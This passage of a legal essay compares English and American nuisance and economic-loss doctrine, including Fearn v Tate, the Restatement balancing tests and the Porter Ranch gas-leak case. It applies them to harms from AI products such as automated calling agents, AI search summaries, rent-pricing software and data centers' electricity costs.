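Even an ordinary activity can become unlawful if the motive is bad enough. In *Hollywood Silver Fox Farm v Emmett* (1936), a landowner who wanted to sell building plots disliked the sign of the fox farm next door. When the farm's owner refused to take it down, the landowner sent his son to fire a shotgun near the boundary during the breeding season, knowing that frightened vixens may refuse to mate or may kill their cubs. Shooting on one's own land in the country is ordinary, and breeding foxes is an unusually delicate trade, but the farm won because the purpose of the shooting was to harm it. Section 829 of the Restatement reaches the same result for conduct whose only purpose is to harm somebody.

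AI harms are usually side effects that the people responsible did not seek and did not much care about. The fox case would help against a man who sets an AI agent to ring his former wife's bakery all day, but rarely against the agent's developer. American law makes a claim against the developer somewhat easier, because section 825 applies the same broad idea of intention to nuisance that the Bradleys relied on against the smelter. A developer who keeps a product running after a thousand complaints could meet that definition without acting out of spite.

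### Who was there first

The confectioner in *Sturges* was there before the doctor's consulting room, and English law lets people acquire a right to make a noise by making it for twenty years. The court held that the twenty years began only when the noise disturbed somebody who could sue, which happened when the doctor built the room. A rule that favoured the first arrival would have let the confectioner decide, without paying anything, what the doctor could do in his own garden.

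In *Coventry v Lawrence*, Lord Neuberger suggested an exception to the rule that people can sue over a nuisance that was there before them. A claim might fail if the activity bothered nobody until the claimant built on neighbouring land or changed its use. The activity would have to affect only the senses, be lawful and reasonably run, and get no worse. Chen points out that these conditions almost contradict *Sturges*, which Lord Neuberger distinguished by saying that the doctor who sued had merely extended an existing building.

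No current AI practice has gone on in the same form for close to twenty years, so its operators cannot rely on long use. Lord Neuberger's exception might help them more. A company could say that its web crawler caused no trouble until a site's owner moved to a cheaper server that couldn't handle the traffic. It would then have to show that the crawling had not increased since, which could be difficult because crawling tends to increase.

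### The view from the Tate

*Fearn v Tate Gallery* raised several of these questions. In 2016 the Tate Modern gallery in London opened a ten-storey extension with a free viewing platform on the top floor, which attracted 500,000 to 600,000 people a year. From its south side, visitors could see straight into glass-walled flats about 34 metres away. Some waved, a few used binoculars, and many took photographs that ended up on social media. The gallery shortened the opening hours on that side and posted signs and guards, but this had little effect. The owners of four flats asked a court to stop the viewing or award them damages.

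The claimants won by three votes to two in the Supreme Court, after losing in both courts below. Six of the nine judges who heard the case thought they should lose (New Law Journal, 2023). The Court of Appeal held that overlooking could never be a nuisance, however oppressive. All five Supreme Court justices rejected that view and disagreed only about whether the overlooking in this case was a nuisance.

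The trial judge accepted that staring could be a nuisance but found none here. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, identified three errors. First, the judge considered whether the gallery was using its land reasonably, when he should have considered whether the use was common and ordinary. Second, he held it against the residents that they had chosen to live behind glass. Lord Leggatt agreed that this would have defeated their claim if the gallery had been using its building ordinarily, but someone whose use is abnormal cannot complain that the neighbours' building is easy to see into. Third, the judge expected the residents to put up blinds or net curtains, which made the victims responsible for avoiding the effects of the gallery's abnormal use.

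According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, courts should first ask whether the interference is substantial. If it is, the defendant is liable unless they can show that their use of the land is common and ordinary, given the character of the area. The court found that constant observation by hundreds of thousands of people was a substantial interference, and that inviting the public to admire a view from a platform was not an ordinary use of land, even for an art museum in a built-up part of south London.

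Lord Leggatt distrusted the word "reasonable" because he thought it stated a result without explaining how to reach it, and let judges consider the public interest without saying so. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment, he wrote that he suspected the lower courts did not want "a few wealthy property owners" to spoil everybody else's view of London. He held that a court may consider public benefit when deciding whether to award money instead of closing the platform, but that public benefit cannot justify leaving the victims with nothing. He preferred a test based on equality. People who use their homes in the usual way ask no more of their neighbours than their neighbours ask of them, but the gallery was asking for much more.

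Lord Sales, joined by Lord Kitchin, would have kept reasonableness as the test, judged objectively and in light of the area. He thought that both buildings were unusual, that the occupants of both needed to compromise, and that the trial judge was entitled to expect the residents to use normal screening. He objected that the majority's test made one consideration decide nearly everything and would discourage new uses of land. FTB Chambers' *Fearn v Tate [2023] UKSC 4* explains that, in his view, neighbours may reasonably have to accept the harm from some activities even though nobody has done them there before. An AI company in an English court would probably want to rely on that view, but it comes from the dissent.

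### What the critics say about "ordinary"

Field reports from Australia, in *Uncommon And Unordinary*, that academic lawyers have received the majority's test coolly. Much of the criticism concerns how much now depends on the word "ordinary". Chen explains that before 2023, whether an activity fitted its neighbourhood did not settle whether it was a nuisance. Now an unusual activity is unlawful if the interference is substantial, while an ordinary one is lawful however substantial the interference. As Lord Sales objected, Bramwell said that ordinary uses escape liability, but not that only ordinary uses do.

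The result may also depend on how broadly the judge describes the activity. The Tate's activity is ordinary for that part of London if described as running an art museum, but not if described as running a viewing platform. Lord Leggatt used the narrower description for the Tate but described the residents' activity broadly, as living at home, and did not dwell on the trial judge's finding that the glass flats were not typical of the area. Ortega thinks this was artificial, because people buy such flats partly to look out of them. He sees the case as a dispute between two groups enjoying unusual views, and he notes that the majority gave no rule for a clash between two abnormal uses.

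AI makes this difficulty worse because almost any AI product can be described as something ordinary. A program that reads a million people's public posts and scores their reliability as tenants can be described as "checking references" or as something no landlord could have done ten years ago. Both descriptions are true, and the test offers no way to choose between them.

Allan Beever, whose 2013 book on nuisance Lord Leggatt cited, defends *Fearn*. In *Nuisance and the Private Space* (2025), he calls it one of the most important decisions of recent times because it recognised that owning a home includes a right to a private space. On that reading, the case would help people whose homes are within sight of an AI camera, but it would do little for a business that has lost customers. Neyers and McDonagh (2025), in *A Defence of the 'Physicalist Heresy'*, object that the court considered only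 how intense the staring was and skipped an earlier step in the analysis. They urge Canada's Supreme Court not to follow *Fearn*.

Lord Leggatt also may not have excluded the public interest. *Visual Intrusion, Public Interests and Private Nuisance* (2023), a comment in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, suggests that the lower courts' difficulty in excluding it shows how hard this is, and that it would be better for judges to discuss the public interest openly. The comment also highlights Lord Leggatt's remarks that the staring was so intense because most visitors had phones with cameras and could post the pictures. The court therefore readily treated an old annoyance as a new wrong once technology had multiplied it, which is encouraging for people with complaints about AI.

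### The American balance

The Restatement relies mainly on the weighing that Lord Leggatt rejected. Under section 826(a), an intentional interference is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the utility of the conduct. Section 827 measures gravity by the extent and character of the harm, the social value of what the victim was doing, how well that activity suited the area, and how hard it would have been for the victim to avoid the harm. A court applying this last factor would consider whether the victim could have put up net curtains, which Lord Leggatt refused to do. Section 828 measures utility by the social value of the conduct's main purpose, its suitability to the area, and how impracticable it would have been to prevent the interference.

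Taking care is not a defence under this test, just as it was not for the homeowner with the basement workshop. In a New Mexico case published on NMOneSource, the operators of a plant had taken steps to reduce its impact and had complied with the requests of city and state officials, but the court rejected this defence.

Section 826(b) (quoted in full in Simmons 2009) gives the victim another way to win. An interference is also unreasonable if the harm is serious and the defendant could feasibly continue after paying for it and for similar harm to others. A factory worth far more than the damage it causes can therefore keep running, but it has to pay for the damage, much as the cement plant did in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*. The section turns Bramwell's argument about bricks into a rule. Not every state accepts this rule. Idaho's supreme court rejected it in 1985, in a case about a cattle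 feedlot, because it feared the rule would harm the state's farms, mines and sawmills.

Three further sections let a court find for the victim without a full balancing. Section 829A covers harm so severe that nobody should have to bear it without compensation. Section 830 covers significant harm that the defendant could practicably avoid without undue hardship. Section 831 applies where the victim's activity suits the area and the defendant's does not, which brings American law quite close to *Fearn*.

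American judges also have their own idea of ordinary life. Gardner (2026), in *A Fairly Helpful Clew*, found that they never treated new cafés, barbershops, traffic or blocked views as nuisances in growing cities, even when these lowered the value of the house next door. Open Casebook suggests seeing a nuisance judge either as someone who finds the boundary between two people's rights or as a regulator who decides whose interests should prevail. *Fearn* fits the first description better, and the Restatement fits the second.

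A general-purpose AI model is hard to weigh in this way. Section 828 refers to the main purpose of the conduct, but the same model may tutor children, draft contracts and write fraudulent emails. A judge could weigh the utility of the whole model, which would make almost any single harm look small, or only the utility of the feature that caused the harm. Weighing the feature seems fairer, since the victim usually wants the company to change only that feature. The cost of prevention is also hard to estimate, because a safeguard that would take months of retraining now may need only a cheap filter later in the year.

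### One dispute under both tests

Take again the AI agent that telephones clinics to look for cancelled appointments. Suppose it costs forty clinics a total of $400,000 a year in staff time and lost patients, and produces benefits of $1 million a year. A shared booking system would end the calls and cost the company $250,000 a year. The service's net benefit to everyone combined is $600,000 a year if the company does nothing, and $750,000 if it pays for the booking system.

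Under section 826(a), a judge should compare the $400,000 of harm with the $250,000 the company saves by not buying the booking system, which is less, because the company can provide the service without the harm. Comparing the harm with the service's full $1 million benefit would wrongly excuse the company. Section 830 leads to liability more directly, since a company that keeps the whole benefit could buy the booking system and still have $750,000. So does section 826(b), since the company could compensate the clinics in full and keep $600,000. If it had to pay them $400,000 a year, it would presumably buy the booking system.

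An English judge would need few of these figures. The average clinic loses $10,000 a year, which is probably a substantial interference. If automated calling on this scale is not common and ordinary, the company is liable, even if the precaution would cost $5 million. If it is ordinary, the company is not liable so long as it shows proper consideration for the clinics. Refusing to spend $250,000 to save them $400,000 might show a lack of proper consideration, but English judges have no formula for deciding that.

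The answers diverge more if we change the facts. In the table, the harm is always $400,000 and the total benefit $1 million.

| Facts | English test after *Fearn* | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual practice; precaution costs $250,000 | Liable | Liable |
| Ordinary practice; precaution costs $250,000 | Liable only if skipping it shows a lack of proper consideration | Liable |
| Ordinary practice; no precaution exists | Not liable | Liable in states that accept section 826(b), if the harm is serious |
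| Unusual practice; no precaution exists; company keeps only $300,000 of the benefit | Liable | Probably not liable, unless the harm is severe or the practice is out of place |

In the last case, most of the benefit goes to the patients who get earlier appointments. The company cannot pay $400,000 out of $300,000, so section 826(b) no longer applies, and the total benefit still exceeds the harm. AI companies that sell cheaply or lose money could often make this argument, and the clinics would in effect subsidise the patients. The English test avoids that outcome, but only for practices that are still unusual.

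Both tests also fail if the harm is spread thinly enough. If the same $400,000 in harm were spread among 40,000 people, each would bear $10 of it, and none would have suffered a substantial interference.

### Ordinary by what date?

The English test works best where habits change slowly. Bramwell could list burning weeds and repairing houses because people had done both for centuries and would go on doing them. An AI practice can become common between the claim and the trial. The *Fearn* litigation took about six years from the claim to the Supreme Court's judgment. If clinics sued over the calls when one company was making them, and half the city's patients had such an agent by the time of the trial, the judge would have to decide which date's habits to apply. Habits at the time of the calls seem the right measure for past harm. But an order about future calls would have to take account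 of how people now behave, so the company might owe damages for the early calls and still be free to make many more.

This gives both sides a reason to hurry. A company gains by spreading a practice before anyone can challenge it. Ortega thinks conservative landowners might sue early over rooftop bars or viewing galleries to stop them from becoming part of the neighbourhood's character. He is less worried than Lord Sales about the effect on innovation, because planning authorities already manage most new uses of land and a neighbourhood's idea of what is ordinary can change. AI practices seldom need anything like planning permission, so courts would have a larger role in deciding which new ones are acceptable.

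It is also unclear whose behaviour should count. If a supplier changes a default setting, a million customers can be doing something new by the next morning, though hardly any of them chose it. Counting customers would make the practice common at once. It would be more faithful to Bramwell to ask whether people on both sides have lived with the practice and broadly accept it, since that acceptance takes time to develop.

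Even a settled practice may be harmful. Shavell (2024) criticises a similar feature of American law, which makes people liable without fault for dangerous activities only if the activities are uncommon. Hunting, construction and natural gas transmission escape that liability because they are common, however dangerous they are. The same objection applies to *Fearn*, and it is stronger for AI, because a harmful practice does more total damage as it spreads, which is also when the English test begins to excuse it.

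## Harm through markets: competition, prices and lost income

A shopkeeper who loses her business to a cheaper rival is usually hurt more than a neighbor who loses sleep to a noisy bar, yet she normally has no claim against the rival. Her claim fails however large her loss is, before a court considers whether the rival's conduct is ordinary or does more harm than good. Judges settled this rule long before economists had a theory of it. The rule has limits, and some of the biggest complaints about AI involve cases close to them.

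### Schoolmasters, ducks and a barber

In 1410 two masters of the grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. They had charged 24 or 40 pence a quarter for each child until the competition forced them down to 12, according to the case record in Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*. Their lawyer, Skrene, pointed out that the owner of a market could sue anyone who set up a rival market that harmed it, and he wanted the same protection for a school.

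Justice Hankford answered with an example about mills. If my neighbour builds a second mill and mine earns less, I have suffered a loss but no legal wrong, which lawyers still call *damnum absque injuria*. But if he interferes with the stream that drives my wheel, he has wronged me in law. Justice Hill added that a man as learned as the masters who comes to teach children does a charitable thing and makes people's lives easier. The masters lost and had to pay a penalty for suing.

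The case is more complicated than its reputation suggests, because the judges also had objections unrelated to competition. The masters relied on the Prior of Lanthony's ancient right to appoint the town's schoolmaster, and Chief Justice Thirning thought his court could not try that right because teaching was a spiritual matter. Hill also thought the masters held only a temporary office, with no lasting interest in the school. Skrene was right about markets, because a market's owner held an exclusive right to it. Medieval law could therefore treat competition as a nuisance, but only if the established trader already had a right to keep others out.

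Around 1707, Chief Justice Holt returned to the example of schools in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*. Keeble made good money from a decoy pond, which lures wild ducks so that the owner can catch them. The defendant, who also had a decoy pond according to Quimbee's *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, fired guns from his own land to frighten Keeble's ducks away. He objected that he had stayed on his own ground and that nobody owns wild ducks, but Holt found for Keeble. Holt said that anyone may open a second school and draw pupils away from the first, but "he must not shoot guns at the scholars". On that reasoning, the defendant was free to draw Keeble's ducks away with a better pond.

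Two centuries later a Minnesota barber, Edward Tuttle, complained that a rich banker named Cassius Buck had opened a rival barber's shop purely to ruin him. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), Justice Elliott wrote that taking customers by charging less is generally fair competition, but that a man commits a wrong if he runs a shop at a loss solely to drive out a rival and means to close it once the rival has gone. Calling this competition, he wrote, was "a perversion of terms". But he did not think Tuttle had alleged enough, because without its adjectives the complaint described an ordinary new barber's shop, and Tuttle had not claimed that Buck was losing money or planned to close. Most of Elliott's colleagues disagreed and let the case continue.

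An AI company that sells below cost looks a little like Buck, but Elliott's rule would not apply to it, because it hopes to make money from the customers it wins and does not plan to shut down once the translators have gone. American antitrust law might apply, though since 1993 the US Supreme Court has required a rival who complains of predatory pricing to prove that the price was below cost and that the seller was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Keeble's case is the better precedent for a small travel site whose competitor sends thousands of AI agents to clog its booking page. Those agents drive customers away, and it would not matter that the competitor also runs a good booking page of its own.

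### When money only changes hands

Economists have a separate reason for not restraining competitors. Jacob Viner distinguished pecuniary from technological effects in 1931, and Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) took up the distinction. A technological externality changes what people can produce or enjoy with the resources they have. If soot settles on a laundry's sheets, the laundry needs more soap and labour to get the same sheets clean. A pecuniary externality, such as the old baker's lost custom, does not change what can be produced or enjoyed with those resources. One of Viner's cases was an industry that drives up the price of its own supplies by expanding. The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Scitovsky's opening sentence called the concept of external economies "one of the most elusive in economic literature", and Lagueux, in *Learning from the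 debate on externalities*, thought the sentence could have stood unchanged forty years later.

The example of a translator shows why the difference matters. Suppose she translates 100 pages a month at $50 a page, and each page takes time that she could sell elsewhere for $25. An AI service appears, and she has to cut her price to $30 to keep her customers. She loses $2,000 a month, and her customers save the same amount. She translates the same pages with the same effort, so nothing of value is lost. The lower price also attracts people who want another 20 pages a month and value each page at $40. They gain $10 a page and she gains $5, for a combined gain of $300. Overall, she is $1,900 a month worse off and her customers are $2,200 better off.

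A court that made the AI company pay her the $1,900 would be charging it for a change that did more good than harm. By contrast, if the noise from the bar's music makes every page take twice as long, she loses another $2,500 worth of time a month, and nobody else receives it.

The calculation is less favorable to AI if the translator loses all her customers. Suppose the machine translates the original 100 pages a month at a cost of $5 each. That frees $2,500 worth of her time for $500, a gain of $2,000 a month, provided she finds other work at the same pay. If she spends a year looking for that work, the freed hours produce nothing, and the machine uses up $500 a month to do work she could have done in time that had no other use. Economists who say that competition merely moves money around usually assume that the displaced worker finds another job fairly soon.

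The standard argument for ignoring losses caused by price changes assumes, among other things, that people can insure against them. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser 1982) states the objection in its title. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a stated event happens, and hardly anyone can buy one that pays out if software becomes able to do their job. Before anybody knew which jobs AI would take over, translators and plumbers might gladly have agreed to share the risk. Without such a contract, a fall in the price of translation takes money from a translator when she needs it most.

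Greenwald and Stiglitz reached a more general result in 1986, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. They showed that when people lack information or cannot insure against every risk, there is almost always a tax that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. A government could achieve this without supplying the missing information or insurance. The effects of price changes in such an economy do not simply cancel out, unlike in the translator's first month.

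This result weakens the economic case for ignoring market harm, but it does little to help plaintiffs. It applies to practically every price in a real economy, so a court that treated it as a ground for liability would also have to hear an established baker's complaint against a new competitor. Greenwald and Stiglitz had taxes in mind as the remedy, and a legislature can tax a whole industry and support the people it displaces without deciding who wronged whom.

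### The deli and the gas leak

A rival may take a business's customers because the law protects the freedom to compete. That reason does not cover someone who drives customers away through mere carelessness, so courts rely instead on the rule against recovering pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property.

On December 7, 1997, part of a 39-storey office tower on Madison Avenue in New York fell into the street. The city closed fifteen blocks for at least two weeks, and a delicatessen half a block away stayed shut for five. Chief Judge Kaye (2001), in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc*, held that the deli could not recover its lost income in negligence. Her court decided the case together with another about a collapse near Times Square, where the possible claimants included hot-dog vendors,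 taxi drivers and Broadway productions. She found no satisfactory way to distinguish among these people by location, so she limited the owners' duty to people who had suffered personal injury or property damage. A later decision on FindLaw also rejected a claim, even though the claimant's property was in the "zone of danger".

The Supreme Court of California faced the same question after a much larger accident. In October 2015, natural gas began escaping from an underground storage facility near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb of about 30,000 people. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved out. A taekwondo school and a day-care business lost pupils, and a building contractor lost a quarter of its business. The businesses sued the gas company for negligence, seeking their lost income. The trial judge let them proceed, reasoning that companies that escape part of the cost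 of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions".

Justice Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, accepted that these losses were real and foreseeable but denied the claims. He argued mainly that financial harm has no natural stopping point. An oil spill coats a limited number of boats, but the marina shops also lose income, as do their suppliers, the suppliers' employees and so on. He quoted Benjamin Cardozo's 1931 warning about "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A company facing such liability might give up a useful activity, and it would struggle to buy insurance because no insurer could estimate the total. A restaurant could insure itself more easily, because it knows roughly what it would lose if it had no customers for a month.

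The businesses proposed compensating every business within five miles of the leak. Cuéllar could see no reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1. He also thought that tying liability to the evacuation zone would be dangerous, because a company that had to pay every business inside it would have a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by withholding information from the officials who draw it. Paying only businesses that closed would encourage an 80-seat restaurant with a handful of customers to close too. Limiting the period of liability was no easier, since the owners said trade would never be the same while the gas storage facility remained.

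Lost income like the translator's can also exceed the loss to society. Many people who left Porter Ranch kept eating out and shopping where they moved, so businesses there gained some of the sales that Porter Ranch lost. If the gas company had paid for every lost sale, it would have paid more than the leak cost society. But part of the loss was waste, because cooks in empty restaurants had nobody to cook for.

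### Is the rule too blunt?

Cuéllar called the rule "the least-worst" available and admitted that it can look arbitrary, since someone with a slight physical injury can sue while a financially ruined shopkeeper cannot. In *When Losses Are Too Big* (2020), Nockleby, a law professor who had helped to organise a brief in the case, argues that California should have made an exception. He accepts the rule for a car crash that blocks a tunnel, where a small mistake can delay thousands of commuters, but rejects it for a huge environmental disaster caused by one badly negligent company. A consultant hired by the state's utilities regulator found that the company had already had more than sixty leaks in its well casings and had not investigated them in detail. Nockleby says the evacuation's five-mile zone and four-month duration would have provided a workable limit on claims.

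He has a fair point about arbitrary lines. Courts often draw them, including the one around physical damage. Cuéllar's worry about evacuations is harder to answer because it applies to any rule that makes a company pay more when officials warn more people.

New Jersey's highest court took a more generous approach in 1985. A railway fire had closed an airline's terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours, and the court allowed the airline to sue because it belonged to an identifiable group whose losses the railway had particular reason to expect. Other American courts have almost unanimously declined to follow that decision, but judges sometimes reach similar results by considering the rule's purpose. Judge Martin (2022), in *William Metrose Ltd. Bldr./Dev. v Waste Mgt. of N.Y., L.L.C*, refused to dismiss a claim by a housing developer who said the stench from a landfill had stopped him from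 selling his plots. She reasoned that New York's rule exists to prevent an unmanageable number of claims, and that no other business had come forward in more than four years.

California's legislature has made its own exception. After an oil spill, people who earn at least 25% of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover lost profits without proving fault. Cuéllar thought lawmakers were better placed than judges to write such rules, and an arbitrary threshold like 25% does seem to fit better in a statute than in a judgment.

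These were mostly negligence cases, and the rule has less force in private nuisance. A business can usually claim income it loses because of interference with its own premises, as Pearson could when the computer spoiled the pictures on his televisions. His financial loss followed from an injury to his use of his shop. A nearby café that depended on Pearson's customers would have had no claim.

Cuéllar expressly left open whether the problem of drawing lines is the same online. He mentioned *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let hospital employees sue their employer over a data breach even though their losses were purely financial. The employer knew whose records it held. Server logs could likewise show which businesses an AI agent had disrupted, so a judge would not need to set a geographic boundary. But the losses would still spread to those businesses' suppliers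 and staff.

### Workers and publishers

Using American payroll records, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. A young programmer who cannot find a job because companies use AI instead has suffered a serious harm, but nuisance reasoning excludes it almost completely. The AI company is in the position of the second school in the Gloucester case, and she has even less of a claim to the work than the Gloucester masters had to their pupils, because they had been appointed and she had not. Her loss may be much larger than the translator's example implies if she spends years out of work, but that is an argument for policy of the kind that Greenwald and Stiglitz's result supports.

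Labour law gives some protection, mostly to people who already have jobs. American employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of a worker's pay. Unions can also negotiate a contractual right that common-law courts refuse to recognise. Hollywood's screenwriters did so in 2023, when they won limits on how studios may use AI to write scripts.

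Publishers have a better case than workers, but it is still a weak one in nuisance. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% on pages without one. Taken alone, the lost visits are a result of competition, because readers found an answer sooner and publishers never had a right to their visits.

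But Google makes its summaries partly from the publishers' articles, as if the second schoolmaster had taught by standing under the first one's window and repeating his lessons. Nuisance law would probably still not help the publishers, since the Australian racecourse lost when a radio station broadcast its races from next door. Copyright law might help if a summary copies an article's wording closely enough and no exception applies.

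Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google under antitrust law in September 2025. It alleged that Google uses its dominance in search to make publishers supply material for its AI summaries, because a site that refuses risks losing its place in the ordinary results. Google called the claims meritless. If Penske is right, Google's conduct is closer to firing guns at the decoy pond than to opening a second school, because publishers would be giving up their articles under pressure rather than losing readers to a better product.

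### Rents and electricity bills

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them keep rents up. In November 2025 the department announced a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents. It also agreed to train its models on competitors' non-public data only if the data was at least a year old.

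A tenant who pays $100 more a month has suffered a purely financial loss through a price, so nuisance law would reject his claim for the same reason it rejects the old baker's. Yet his case is much stronger, because the argument for leaving prices alone depends on sellers competing. Suppose a let flat costs its landlord $300 a month in upkeep, and a tenant would pay up to $1,500 for it. If shared software recommendations hold the rent at $1,600, the flat stands empty and the two together lose $1,200 of value every month. American antitrust law has prohibited agreements to fix prices since 1890, and a tenant suing under it need not show any interference with his home. But an agreement is hard to prove when landlords may never have spoken to each other and each simply accepted what the software recommended.

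Data centers raise electricity prices without any such agreement. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of thirteen eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of those payments for the year beginning in June 2025 to existing and expected data centers. Data centers are an example of Viner's expanding industry, which bids up the price of something other people also need. Much of the money that households lose goes to the owners of power plants, and the higher price encourages the building of more plants.

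A data center's neighbor could sue in nuisance over the noise of its cooling fans, but not over a rise in her electricity bill. Electricity fits the economic theory poorly, however, because households cannot choose another grid, and regulators rather than a competitive market decide how to divide the cost of new lines among customers. If regulators spread the cost of a line built for one data center over everybody, households pay for something they did not order. Utility regulators can correct this directly. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved a rule requiring new data centers in the area served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from having to pay for equipment that a data center asked for and then barely used.

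### The price of Bitcoin

Suppose an AI company announces that one of its models has found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but doesn't say which algorithms are weak. Bitcoin owners rely on cryptography to keep others from spending their coins, so many of them sell and the price falls sharply.

Someone who holds ten coins would lose money even though he still had all ten. Courts would almost certainly treat this as pure economic loss, whereas any court would recognise the harm if a thief had used a flaw in Bitcoin's cryptography to take his coins. If he tried nuisance instead, he would face the rule that defeated the Michigan landowners in *Adkins*, under which a price drop caused by buyers' fear does not prove harm to the property itself. He would also have to explain what the company had done to him. If the cryptography has a flaw, the flaw existed before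 the model found it, and the earlier price was too high. If it has none, the price fell because of other people's mistaken fear.

Commodities law is more relevant than nuisance law here. American regulators treat Bitcoin as a commodity and can pursue fraud and manipulation in its market. That power would cover a company that spread a false warning to profit from the fall in price. Liability for an honest warning would raise the same problem that worried Cuéllar about evacuation zones. If a laboratory had to compensate everyone who lost money when it announced a weakness, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

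## Harm to rights that everyone shares

An oil spill that closes a bay can ruin a fisherman even if no oil touches his boat. He usually has no claim in negligence because he has lost only money, and he has none in private nuisance because he doesn't own the water. He may still be able to sue in public nuisance, because everyone had a right to fish in the bay and he made his living from it. Over the past thirty years, governments have tried to extend public nuisance from blocked roads and dirty rivers to paint, guns and opioids. Much of the argument in those cases has been about whether the harm was to a right people hold in common or to many people separately. A government that sues an AI company will face the same argument.

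### What the claimant has to prove

Under section 821B of the Restatement, the claimant must first identify a public right. In the polluted stream example, the hundred riverside owners each lost their own water, but the public shared the right to catch the fish. The Restatement contrasts this kind of shared right with the right not to be assaulted, defamed or defrauded, which everyone has but each person holds separately. If a chatbot's answers defame ten thousand people, each of them has suffered a private wrong.

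Even a right to fish can be hard to classify as public or private. In the 1890s, a lumber company whose waste was killing fish in the Truckee River argued that the river was not navigable, so only the owners along the bank had a right to fish there and the public had lost nothing. The Supreme Court of California ruled against the company because wild fish belonged to the people of the state, no matter who owned the banks.

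The interference must also be unreasonable, and section 821B gives three grounds for finding that it is. The first is that it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, as a pond that breeds malarial mosquitoes does. The second is that a statute or regulation already prohibits the conduct. The third is that the conduct is continuing or has lasting effects, and the person responsible knows, or has reason to know, that it significantly affects the public right. An AI company that broke a specific safety law would therefore be easier to sue than one whose conduct was new and worrying but not prohibited.

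The claimant then has to connect the defendant to the harm. Some courts ask whether the defendant controlled the source of the harm when the harm occurred. Others ask whether the defendant played a substantial part in creating the problem. A man who empties a tanker of sewage into a river is responsible under either test, but a company that sold a tin of paint in 1940 may be responsible only under the second.

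Section 821C covers who may sue. An official who represents the community does not have to show a personal loss, but a private person seeking damages must show a special injury. Young explains in *Unfriended* that the fisherman qualifies because he relies on the water in a way that bathers do not. The delicatessen near the collapsed tower on Madison Avenue also sued for public nuisance, but it lost because every other business in the closed blocks, including the hot-dog vendors, had suffered the same kind of loss.

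The rule has a weak basis in precedent. Antolini (2001), in *Modernizing Public Nuisance*, points out that the famous passage in the case behind it concerned hypothetical facts that the judges did not have to decide. She also dates the case to 1535, not 1536 as most lawyers do. The rule is still useful because it leaves one official to act on a harm that thousands of people share, which avoids thousands of lawsuits.

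Some public bodies also have to show a special injury. California's statute lets only a district attorney, county counsel or city attorney sue on the public's behalf, so a school district there might have to show one. A group of non-profit hospitals in Maine lost an opioid case in 2025 because their losses were not distinct enough from the public's.

### Lead paint in two states

In 1999, Rhode Island sued former makers of lead pigment in a case that tested whether a product inside private homes can interfere with a public right (Williams, Suttell and colleagues, *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc.*, 2008). A jury found three of the companies liable in 2006. Cleaning up the contaminated homes would have cost them an estimated $2.4 billion (Goodwin, *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State's Public Nuisance Claim*, 2008), but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict by four votes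 to none.

*State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, gives two reasons why the public nuisance claim failed. Public rights concern "indivisible resources" such as air and water, and the companies no longer controlled the lead pigment when it harmed children. The judges regarded a child's right not to be poisoned as the child's own. *How and Why the Supreme Court of Rhode Island Made the Right Decision* (Sebok, 2008) agrees that an interest does not become a public right just because everybody shares it.

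One way to check whether a right is indivisible is to ask whether anyone could repair the harm for one person at a time. A landlord can make one flat safe by stripping its lead paint, even if the flat next door still has it, but cleaning a polluted river for one angler means cleaning it for everyone who uses it.

Two of the companies that won in Rhode Island, Sherwin-Williams and NL Industries, lost in California nine years later, along with ConAgra. The California Court of Appeal upheld a finding that they had created a public nuisance in ten cities and counties. The court recognised a public right to housing that does not poison children, according to *Court Upholds Landmark Judgment Against Sherwin Williams Conagra And NL Industries*, an account by the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, which welcomed the result. The companies could be held liable even though no statute had declared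 indoor lead paint unlawful, as Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017) notes.

California's judges held the companies liable for promoting lead paint for the insides of homes although they knew it was dangerous, a point that *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (Neltner, 2017) emphasises. This largely answers the objection about control, because the companies controlled their advertisements even if they later lost track of their paint. Basing liability on promotion also limited what they owed. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund, but the appeal judges found too little evidence linking the promotion to homes built after 1950 and told him to recalculate the amount. California's supreme court declined to hear the companies' appeal.

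Rhode Island's judges followed the Restatement's stream example more closely. That example treats riverside farmers' loss of water as private, even though healthy farms, like a housing stock, are important to a whole community. California's judges had the better approach to responsibility, and it is more useful for AI. A developer that advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist, while its own tests showed that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, would have acted much like the paint companies. The comparison would not hold if customers had found that use for themselves.

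### Three rulings on opioids

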